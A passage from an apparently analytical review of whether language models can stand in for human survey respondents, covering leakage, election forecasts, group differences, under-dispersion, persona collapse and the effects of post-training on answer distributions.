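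The risk of recall depends on whether the model was trained before or after the result was known. Sun and colleagues simulated the 2020 presidential vote with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, so its training text could have contained the result many times. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, months before the vote, so Argyle and colleagues' match for 2020 can't be recall of that result. The model could still generalise easily from earlier elections, since a strong Republican's vote was about as predictable in 2020 as in 2016.

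It is also unclear what counts as recall. A model asked about Donald Trump's approval rating may have been trained on the same poll that researchers are testing it on, or on thousands of other polls with the same question. Or it may have learned from ordinary political writing that Republicans like him and Democrats don't. Models should have this last kind of knowledge if the argument from training text is right, and it shouldn't count against them. But a model can copy a published percentage without using a persona, and that percentage will be out of date once opinion changes.

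Leakage also makes a model's average error understate its error on new questions. Suppose a model is off by 2 points on questions whose poll results were in its training data and by 12.8 points on other questions. If nine out of ten questions in a backtest are of the first kind, its average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12.8, or about 3.1 points. A client who commissions a simulation of something new should expect an error about four times as large. Backtests tend to have this mix because researchers take their questions from published surveys.

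Researchers can also leak results through their choice of prompt. Someone who tries twenty prompts on the last election and reports the best one has used the election result to choose the prompt, even if that result was not in the model's training data.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight sells surveys of real people to academics, companies and investors, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models can't replace human respondents. Its choices of prompt and model therefore deserve a close look. But its reports are unusually detailed, and some of their results favour the simulations.

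*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments by the company. In the first, GPT-4o-mini answered three questions as each of 1,500 real respondents, given their demographic traits and party. Its estimate of Trump's approval was about four points from the survey's figure, but it recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved of him as approving. If 55% of the sample disapproved, for example, that error alone would raise approval by 11 points, so other errors must have lowered it by at least 7 points to bring the estimate that close.

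The first experiment also included a question that pollsters seldom ask, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes can be built or leave the rules unchanged. The model put the wrong side ahead, overstated support for both sides, and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could, called THESEUS. They took 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, which include details such as age, income and education but not politics. They then trained statistical models on about 15,000 Verasight interviews and used them to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a level of news consumption. They gave each profile to GPT-5.4 and had it state the probability of every answer to 16 questions. They weighted the results to match the census and the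 known shares of each political attitude.

The average error was 6.6 percentage points per answer option. It was 1.8 points on whether people would vote for a Democrat or a Republican for Congress, and 2.1 on Trump's approval. A real poll of 1,000 people is only slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 1.3 points for a true share of 45% under simple random sampling. Errors were much larger on other questions, at 8.8 points on DC statehood, 10.1 on willingness to vote for a third-party candidate, 11.0 on the federal budget and 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. The American operation there took place after GPT-5.4's training ended, so the model had no text it could use to estimate how many people had noticed it.

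A bigger silicon sample does not fix errors like these. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many people should cut it by about two thirds. But when Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Newer models, combinations of several models and live news in the prompt did not help either, and some made the answers worse. Having the model reason through each profile before answering helped most, reducing the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

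Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the error to the statistical models that assigned the political attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to GPT-5.4. This split is doubtful because the 3.6 points are the average error on the five assigned attitudes, not on the 16 questions. Average errors from two sources also don't add up exactly, since some of the errors cancel. The errors within parties suggest that GPT-5.4's share is substantial. These errors averaged 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the simulated partisans were too evenly divided.

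An optional feature of THESEUS helped with recent events. The researchers told the model to research a question in depth and estimate the national result, then shifted each simulated person's probabilities until the average lay halfway between the original result and this estimate. This may be a sensible way to forecast a poll, but it doesn't test a simulation well, because if the research turns up a published survey, the system's output will partly reflect real people's answers.

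### Why some new questions are easy

Verasight's results fit two explanations. GPT-5.4 may remember the old questions and be unable to answer new ones, or it may have done better on the old questions because they are the ones that a person's politics predicts best. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and congressional vote choice, and each THESEUS profile included all three. Those traits are much less useful for predicting who has heard the news from Venezuela.

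A separate report helps distinguish between these two explanations. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of those people. The questions ranged from the state of democracy to whether respondents could beat a velociraptor in an unarmed fight. One asked about interest in visiting "Trump Land", a theme park that does not exist. There can't have been much polling on it for the model to recall, yet the average error was only 3.8 points, presumably because Trump voters like the idea and other people don't. Some of the largest errors were on ordinary subjects, including 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones and 30 points on experiences of inadequate medical care.

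A model can extrapolate from what it has learned to a new question if people's answers differ by a trait the persona states. But when the answers depend on something the persona leaves out, such as whether a doctor once ignored someone's symptoms, the model has to estimate the share of people who give each answer from general knowledge, and its estimate is often wrong.

Across the 52 questions that allowed one answer, GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points per option. The average error was smallest on politics, at 12.1 points, and largest on health care, at 23.4. With 305 options, or nearly six per question, this works out to an average total variation distance of about 0.43. The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of the main analysis. It never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40%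 of people had selected.

The difference between this report's 14.5 points and THESEUS's 6.6 doesn't measure progress, because the questions and the method of obtaining answers both differed. GPT-5.2 had to choose one answer for each persona, while GPT-5.4 gave probabilities, which usually come closer to human distributions.

### Pew's verdict

In 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, built digital twins and tested whether their answers could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith's (2026) answer in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* is "Not Really". The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic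 groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

A model gives nearly universal answers when it makes its best guess for each persona and the guesses agree. The exaggerated group differences are harder to reconcile with Verasight's twins, whose parties were too close together. Still, the two organisations reached the same main conclusion from separate simulations. Both depend on surveying people for their work, and Pew holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion. Companies that sell simulated respondents have the opposite interest, so more tests by people who sell neither surveys nor simulations would be useful.

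The human polls used as the standard are also imperfect. Morris and colleagues estimate that between 0.5% and 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling describes respondents who don't take part in good faith and bad actors who use AI to fake responses at scale. A gap between a simulation and a poll may therefore come from errors in the poll. This is one reason to test simulations on elections, where they can be compared with the official vote count.

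### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight used the November 2026 midterm elections to test a simulation on results that did not exist yet. It chose 14 competitive US Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million kinds of voter, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

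The measure was the root-mean-square error of the margin between the two main candidates. This is the square root of the average squared miss across races, so a few large misses count heavily.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

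The polls did better, but they also had a bad year. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports for Pew that polls across the country got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The two methods differed by only one correctly called winner across 14 races, so the gap between them should not be read too precisely.

Nearly half of the simulated voters' squared error came from a lean that all the races shared. The square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around it. Here the root-mean-square error was 8.3 points, which squares to about 69, and the average lean was 5.7 points, which squares to about 32. Without the lean, the error would have been about 6.0 points, against 5.1 for the polls. GPT-6-sol, or at least the whole system, was fairly good at telling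 one state from another and worse at judging how far the country had moved since 2024.

It is unclear how much GPT-6-sol contributed to the whole system's accuracy. The table of voters already included the 2024 results and a human survey of party identification. A forecaster with no language model could have taken each state's 2024 vote, moved it a little towards the Democrats and perhaps come close. The errors also hint that the system relied on this kind of information. They were largest among young voters, independents and people who did not vote in 2024, who lack a firm party loyalty or a past vote for the model to use. GPT-3 was also least accurate for independents.

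Differences between groups of simulated voters were usually in the right direction but too small. They correlated at 0.79 with the differences in the CNN Voter Poll.

An election is close to a best case for simulation. Verasight itself points out that there are few subjects on which Americans have written so much and their identities predict so much. The company also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet published its results. Those answers will test simulation on subjects where the previous election's results are less of a guide.

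### Choosing between two lives

The most favourable evidence of the year comes from a study of life preferences rather than elections. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to read pairs of life stories, each several paragraphs long, and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, hobbies, income and age at death. The researchers made 21,270 different pairs from 28 basic stories by randomly varying details such as income and lifespan. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

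The researchers took care to avoid leakage. A research assistant had written the stories by early November 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the survey ran in the spring of 2025. The researchers collected the model's choices before they published any results, so the results could not have been in GPT-5.4's training data. That data no doubt did include other economists' work on how people trade money against longevity.

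Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person did, agreeing about 66% of the time, or about 68% when it reasoned before choosing. The corresponding correlations were 0.22 between two people, and 0.33 and 0.36 between GPT-5.4 and a person. The correlation here equals the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement, so 61% − 39% gives 0.22.

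Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows people better than they know themselves. The result is partly explained by people's inconsistency. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two choices had a correlation of only 0.49. The researchers model this by assuming that people answer at random in a share ε of cases and otherwise follow their real preference. Two answers from the same person then correlate at (1 − ε)², because they are related only when neither is random. Setting this equal to 0.49 gives an ε of about 30%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 without reasoning gives about 9%.

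The other part is that people want different things. The model of the data implies that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. Random answers narrow this split to 71% and 29% in the survey. A program that always named the more popular life would therefore agree with people 71% of the time, which is more often than a real person would, as in the 70/30 example. GPT-5.4 came near this limit. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, and their data can't rule out 100% in either case.

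The model usually predicted which of these lives most Americans would pick, which is impressive because nobody had published the answers. The researchers also used the choices to work out how much each basic story was worth in terms of income. The model's valuations explained 84% of the variation in people's, with a slope of 1.00. The model valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more than people did and gave about 30% less weight to hardship at work, although neither difference is statistically significant.

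Reasoning made the model better at predicting people's choices but worse at matching how much they valued things. With reasoning, it valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did. Without reasoning, the order of the stories affected its answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

These results concern what the typical person prefers and how strongly. Abdel Haq and colleagues say explicitly that they are not asking whether the model reproduces the distribution of human responses. Judging by their figures, repeated answers from the model probably would not reproduce it. If GPT-5.4 answers at random 9% of the time and otherwise sticks to its choice, a thousand answers about one pair would split about 96 to 4, whereas people split 71 to 29 on average. The model's answers would therefore almost entirely miss the one in five people who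 truly prefer the other life.

Giving GPT-5.4 more information about each respondent did not meaningfully improve the results. The researchers tried adding the person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, money and living longer. GPT-5.4 might still give a more realistic split if asked for percentages.

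### Telling recall from generalisation

If researchers withhold survey results until a model has answered, as the life-story researchers did, the model can't have memorised them. It can still draw on closely related published data, and last year's tables may be enough if the survey repeats last year's questions. The design is strongest when the questions are also unpublished. It needs researchers willing to run a survey and delay publishing the results, and a model fixed at a known date. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5.4 partly because a provider may otherwise change a model without notice.

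Forecasts offer the strongest guarantee that a match isn't recall, provided that the forecaster publishes them before the event and doesn't change them. Until the vote happens, its result can't appear in the training text, and nobody can choose a prompt to fit it. But elections are few, and each resembles the one before, so a fair test compares the model with a simple baseline, such as the last result plus a uniform national swing, and credits the model only with the accuracy it adds.

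New questions are the cheapest option and the closest to what a client would buy. But they are usually also obscure, unsettled or unrelated to party, so a large error has several possible causes. A cleaner test would match each new question with an old one that demographics and party predict equally well. If the model did worse on the new questions, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much recall had helped on the old ones. An ordinary regression fitted to the human answers could estimate how predictable each question is, and Verasight already has much of the data from thousands of interviews on both kinds of question.

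## Differences between groups and variety within them

Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were too much alike. Results from other studies conflict in the same way, and some studies found both errors in the same data. The law of total variance, a basic result in statistics, helps explain how this happens.

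### Two places for disagreement

Answers to a survey question vary because groups have different averages and because people within each group disagree. If Y is a person's answer and G is the person's group, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

The first term on the right is the variance within each group, averaged over the groups. The second is the variance of the group averages.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size approve of a policy. If approval is coded as 1 and disapproval as 0, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share that approves, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both groups. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, which is only 4% of the total variance of 0.25. A pollster would call a 20-point gap large, but a person's group is still a poor guide to their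 answer.

| | Group 1 approving | Group 2 approving | Topline | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Model that gives each group its majority answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model that pulls both groups to 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

On a yes/no question, the overall share of people who say yes determines the total variance, which is 0.25 when half approve. A model that gets this share right also gets the total variance right, but it can still get the split between and within groups wrong. On a rating scale, the total variance can be wrong even when the average is right. If half the public rates a politician at 0 and half at 100, a model that answers 50 for everybody has the right average but no variance.

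Psychologists often express a group difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the example, d is 0.2/0.49, or about 0.41. If a model got both averages right on a rating scale but halved the spread within each group, d would double. Some of the exaggerated differences that studies report may therefore come from too little variety within groups.

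### Why the errors go both ways

If 90% of one group and 60% of the other approve, a model that gives each group its majority answer makes everyone approve, and the real gap of 30 points vanishes. In the first example, the same model widened a 20-point gap to 100 points. Majority answers exaggerate a difference when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50% and erase it when they fall on the same side. A study of partisan controversies will therefore tend to find caricature, and a study of widely shared values will tend to find sameness, even with the same model and prompt.

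When a model states percentages for different groups, it usually makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. If the model's percentages lie halfway between the truth and an even split, it will give 55% and 45%. This halves the gap between the groups and reduces the variance between them to a quarter of its real size. Verasight's simulated partisans, whose answers came from stated probabilities, had this problem.

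The way researchers assemble personas can also shrink group differences. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) drew each persona's eight traits independently of one another, using each trait's distribution in the American National Election Studies. Their simulated Black respondents were therefore no more likely to be Democrats than their simulated white respondents. Any difference between Black and white Americans that comes from their different party affiliations is lost before the model answers any questions.

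### How much variety is missing

Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average feeling thermometer ratings were close to people's, but they warned, among other things, that the ratings varied too little. Shor, Kennedy and Austin note in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) that later research has generally cited the study as evidence of how well language models reproduce topline results.

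Under-dispersion persists in models newer than that version of ChatGPT. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of silicon samples' answers to the World Values Survey is on average only 24% of that of human answers. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, about 94% of the variance is missing. Part of the loss comes from questions about serious moral transgressions, where the models gave nearly the same answer for everyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a median ratio of 0.49 for a model called Socrates-DPO, which gave the same answer every time on 28 of the outcomes tested. Across four datasets, models effectively used fewer answer options than people did on 75% to 99% of the items.

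The law of total variance gives a benchmark for these ratios. If a model always gave the true average answer for each kind of person, its answers would vary only between kinds of people. If the traits in the personas explained 6% of the variance in people's answers, the ratio of standard deviations would be √0.06, or about 0.24. A ratio that low therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about how groups differ, because the traits may explain little of the variance in people's answers.

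*Item-Mean Surrogates* reports that, in one dataset, the model's errors were largest on much the same questions as those of a simple predictor that gives everyone the average answer to each question (a correlation of 0.71 across 133 questions). This suggests that the model had mostly learned how people in general answer and made little use of the descriptions of individuals.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test of 22 candidate questions, also found that simulation was better at ranking questions by their average answer than by the variance of their answers. The simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.71 for averages but only 0.31 for variance, which missed the preregistered threshold. For three of the four group divisions tested, the simulation predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. A survey designer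 could therefore use it to pick questions on which groups will differ, but not to predict how much people will disagree.

A lack of variety in simulated responses can matter even when a study isn't about groups. *Beyond Averages* (2026) draws on unpublished data from a 2010 experiment in which Korean consumers chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. Models reproduced people's preferences under each promotion reasonably well, but not how much the quantities people bought varied, especially at the extremes. A shop that used the simulation to plan its stock would probably misjudge how many customers buy in bulk.

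### Exaggerated and erased differences in musical taste

The clearest evidence that one silicon sample can make both errors comes from a study of musical taste, *Tastes without distinction* (2026). Ma, Zhang and colleagues took 9,249 respondents from a 2012 American survey of participation in the arts. They gave each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural residence to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and asked which of 17 genres that person liked. They drew 60 simulated answers per respondent, about 555,000 in all.

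They then estimated how much each trait changed the chance of liking a genre, holding the other traits constant. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points.

| Genre and comparison | People | Silicon samples |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway, women minus men | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Country, women minus men | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| Hip-hop, white minus other respondents | −11.0 | −43.0 |
| Gospel, white minus other respondents | −12.9 | −6.1 |
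| Pop, white minus other respondents | +7.5 | −16.5 |

The silicon samples caricature the differences between women and men for Broadway and hip-hop, making them several times larger than in the survey. They almost remove the gap for country music, halve the one for gospel and reverse the one for pop. Stereotype explains these results better than any general tendency to exaggerate or compress differences. For example, women in the survey liked country music more than men did, which doesn't match the genre's usual image.

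Simulated samples can match the overall share of people who like a genre and still misstate the differences between groups. GPT-4.1's estimate of the share of Americans who like hip-hop was within one percentage point of the survey's 19%, and DeepSeek R1's was even closer, but the racial gap in the pooled samples was about four times too large. For classic rock, the association between age and liking the genre was too weak, less than half as strong as in the survey. About half of the real respondents liked classic rock, compared with at least 95% of each model's simulated ones, which left hardly any room for groups to differ.

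The silicon samples were also wrong about which genres were strongly associated. The average strength of association (Cramér's V) over all pairs of genres was nearly right, at 0.25 in the silicon samples and 0.26 in the survey, but the correlation between the two sets of values was just 0.06. For example, the association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 in the survey but 0.04 in the silicon samples, while the association between country and bluegrass went from 0.33 to 0.80.

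Ma and colleagues suggest that the training text contains many statements about culture, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but much less about what a representative sample of people listens to. If so, the third premise of the argument from training text is the one that fails, because the persona leads the model to draw on text about a group instead of text by its members. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't test this explanation. It would fit the results for income, which is almost unrelated to liking classical music in the survey but clearly related to it in the silicon samples. The two were linked in the mid-twentieth century, and people still write about that link.

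Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson describe a related failure, in which models flatten identity groups. According to Shor and colleagues' summary, models misrepresent the diversity of views within a group and can reduce a complex identity to a few fixed traits. A persona based mainly on outsiders' descriptions would also flatten the group, since outsiders usually describe what is typical of it.

### Party and rare combinations

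Shor and colleagues tested about 30 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average error was 10 percentage points for all 17,673 respondents together, but 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The overall error was smaller than either party's because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

The researchers also placed respondents and their simulated counterparts on a single left–right scale, based on their answers to all the questions. By this measure, 26 of 27 models put the parties too far apart. The gap was 94% too large for GPT-5 mini and 269% too large for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models generally exaggerated the gap more than smaller ones. This may be because they are better at inferring a partisan position from a party label, so every simulated Republican consistently gives Republican answers.

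Companies often present simulation as a way to survey groups too rare for an ordinary poll to reach in useful numbers. Black Republicans, of whom the survey had 121, are a good test of this claim. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly predicted which side the majority took on only half of the 30 questions, compared with 80% for Republicans as a whole. Shor and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates substantially for less common groups. But their figures for average error don't support this, because the error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 30 for all Republicans.

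Both figures could be right if Black Republicans are closer to evenly divided on many of these issues. An error of 27 points can reverse the predicted majority in a group that splits 55 to 45, but not in one that splits 90 to 10. With only 121 respondents, the survey could also be wrong about the majority on the closest questions. Still, the test shows that the model was no better than chance at predicting this group's majority view, which is the first thing a campaign would want to know.

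### The order and wording of a persona

Changing the order of details in a persona, such as age and party, should not change the simulated answers, because the persona still describes the same person. To test this, Shor and colleagues shuffled the details in 200 personas 100 times and had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the 30 policy questions after each shuffle. The difference between the highest and lowest estimates of public support ranged from 6 points, on increasing border patrols, to 20 points, on limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

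These ranges may make the effect look larger than it is. Across 100 runs, the lowest and highest results are typically about five standard deviations apart, and the standard deviations here were between 1.3 and 4.0 points. If each answer were an independent random draw with a 30% chance of "yes", the percentage of "yes" among 200 answers would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points even without shuffling. Repeating a single order 100 times would show how much of the variation comes from order. A researcher who runs a simulation once still faces the combined uncertainty from order and random sampling.

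Wording can alter the results more systematically. Interviewers often assure people that there are no right answers and ask them to be sincere. Chapala and colleagues put such a preamble before the personas and compared the models' answers with human ones using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The preamble raised GPT-4.1-mini's divergence from 0.078 to about 0.12, because the model's answers bunched more tightly around the socially approved option. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the persona as "you", reliably helped the smallest of three models but made no reliable difference to the divergence of the other two.

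In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, shifted the answers of six small open models. When they reworded the prompt, their original measurements predicted answers to new questions less well than measurements made with the new wording did, in all six models. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often weakened the predictions less. A group difference found with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will produce with another.

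The comparison with human surveys separates errors in the size of group differences from errors in the order of the groups, which a single score would combine. The version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas sometimes matched people worse. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this extra mismatch, as one would expect if the group differences had the right direction but the wrong size. It did not help where the model had the groups in the wrong order.

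### Persona collapse

A natural way to try to add the missing variety is to write longer personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 1,144 people with 26 traits each, from age and country to hobbies and physical appearance, and had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans. Many different descriptions produced a few clusters of similar answers, which they call "persona collapse".

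One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them in the space of possible answers. It ranged from 6% to 80%. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage only slowly, much as a bigger silicon sample barely reduced Verasight's errors. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role play, had the most clustered answers, giving the neutral one 84% of the time. Yet it used a wider range of answers than any other model on a set of moral dilemmas, so a model whose answers cluster on one questionnaire won't necessarily do the same on another.

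In free-text introductions written in character, the models mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. A society simulated this way would look diverse in nationality, but people's class would have little effect on what they said.

When models were instructed to adopt personas with high or low levels of a trait such as extraversion, every model that followed the instructions closely produced a Cohen's d above 6 between the two groups, and one reached 13.7. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with real group differences in personality, which usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because real groups such as men and women are not sorted by the trait being measured. If people were sorted by their own scores, the difference between the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve would be about 4.1.

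The models still exceed that figure, partly because personas with the same assigned level vary so little. On a five-point scale, two averages can differ by at most 4 points, so a d of 13.7 implies a standard deviation of no more than 0.3 points within a level. Extraverts with different jobs, ages and countries gave almost identical answers about their extraversion.

On the moral dilemmas, by contrast, the models' answers may have varied too little with the persona's political ideology, which explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so the share among people could be larger or just as small. They also did not test leading commercial models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

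Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, studied variety among people with the same demographics. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers to 100 questions. They then compared the distances between their answers with the distances between real people's answers, focusing on the respondents who were hardest to match. The resulting score would be about 1 for a fresh sample of real people, and a higher score means that the simulation leaves out some kinds of people.

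Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey, where lower is better. A crude generator scored 1.16 by drawing each answer separately from the group's real response distribution, without accounting for which opinions go together. The generator had an unfair advantage because it used the answers of the same people it was tested against. Still, its score shows how little the models gained from producing each respondent's answers in sequence, with a few earlier answers in the prompt. Larger models and longer answer histories brought some scores close to or below the generator's, but none matched a statistical model that also reproduced the relations between pairs of questions.

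Correcting the models' response distributions question by question removed between a third and a half of the excess over 1. The rest came from how answers combine within a person. Some models stayed too close to typical respondents. Others produced combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the survey, adding unrealistic variety that a check on the standard deviation alone would count as an improvement.

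### When added details help

The evidence on whether richer personas help seems contradictory. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without eight facts about each American respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Adding these facts changed exact agreement with the real person's answer from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

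According to the paper's summary, personas significantly degraded performance in many cases, a stronger claim than these overall results support. Personas did reduce accuracy for a few questions and groups. For the small group who had never had a job, Llama-2-13B's agreement fell from 39% to 31%. Elsewhere, personas raised accuracy for some groups and lowered it for others. The same model's agreement rose by about two points for people on low incomes and fell by about one for those on medium incomes. Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so newer systems may use the same facts better.

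Chapala and colleagues found a large benefit from personas. Over ten questions on American politics and society, GPT-4.1-mini's divergence from the human answers fell from 0.265 with no persona to 0.090 with all eight traits. Removing ideology alone raised it only to 0.098, presumably because party carries much of the same information. Removing both party and ideology raised it to 0.186, so these two traits accounted for about half of the benefit. When the researchers compared each simulated subgroup with its human counterpart, the model reproduced much of the real difference between groups only for party and ideology.

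The personas that helped so much therefore included people's politics, unlike the ones that made no difference. The questions also differed. Gun control and climate change divide Americans by party, as do the questions on which Verasight's simulation did best. For many of the values that the World Values Survey asks about, none of the eight facts that Taday Morocho and colleagues supplied divides people in a comparable way.

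Extra detail in a persona can also make a useful trait less effective. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested personas with only an age and gender against detailed, marketing-style customer profiles. The short personas predicted user behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for profiles written by experts and 52.7% for automatically generated ones. Adding education, decision style and background brought the models' internal representations of different personas closer together, by nearly 60% in one model. Similar representations don't necessarily produce similar answers, but when judging websites, GPT-4o tended to give more similar answers for groups that disagreed more in reality. Some combinations of traits worked much better than others of the same length.

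Before adding a trait, a researcher can check how much it could help at most by dividing the variance between groups by the total variance in an existing survey. In the two-group example, this share is 4%. Xiao and colleagues note that it is typically small for demographic traits in human data, because people differ much more within groups than between them. A trait with a large share helps only if the model has learned how it actually relates to the answer, and for Broadway musicals and gender the models had learned a stereotype. When the share is small, nearly all the variety has to come from the model's own probabilities, even if the model uses the trait perfectly, and post-training tends to narrow those probabilities.

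## How assistant training changes simulated answers, and what can be repaired

Assistant training usually begins with examples of good replies. In a later stage, the model writes its own replies, and software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called a reward, may reflect what human raters prefer or whether an answer is correct. It doesn't depend on how many people would give that answer in a survey.

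### Why rewarded answers crowd out the rest

A model trained only to earn the highest average reward would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if another scored almost as well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. With this penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is the probability of answer x before this stage, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

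Suppose 50% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and a base model matches them exactly. Raters prefer B, perhaps because it sounds the most balanced, and its reward is 3β higher than A's or C's. Training then multiplies B's probability relative to the others by e³, or about 20.

| | A | B | C | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
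| After post-training | 7% | 90% | 3% | 0.60 |
| After post-training, temperature 2 | 20% | 68% | 12% | 0.38 |
| After post-training, temperature 5 | 29% | 47% | 24% | 0.21 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.17 |

Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but never changes their ranking, so it can't put A back ahead of B. In this example, it brings the model's shares closer to people's only by making them more equal, and predicting equal shares requires no model.

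Even when a model ranks the answers correctly, different questions need different temperatures. Suppose a model gives the majority answer a probability of 99% on two yes/no questions, and people split 95/5 on the first and 55/45 on the second. Matching the human split requires a temperature of about 1.6 on the first and about 23 on the second. A researcher without human answers can't know which temperature to use.

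In tests by Meister and colleagues, adjusting the temperature roughly halved the average distance between GPT-4's token probabilities and human answers, from 0.550 to 0.273. Llama 3 70B's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, still worse than the 0.363 obtained by giving every answer option an equal share.

### What SimBench measures

The broadest test of simulated response distributions is *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask people to choose between gambles, describe their own personality or rate how funny a joke is. Others have a correct answer that many people miss. In 7,167 test cases, the model must predict how a dataset's whole pool of participants answered. In the other 6,343, it must predict the answers of a particular group, such as people aged 30 to 49, to questions that such groups answer differently.

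The score shows how much closer a model comes to the human distribution than equal shares would:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / average distance of equal shares).

Both distances are total variation distances, and the average covers all the questions in a dataset. If people split 70/30 on a question and the average distance for equal shares is 0.2, a model that gives 60/40 is off by 0.1 and scores 50. A model that does no better than equal shares scores zero.

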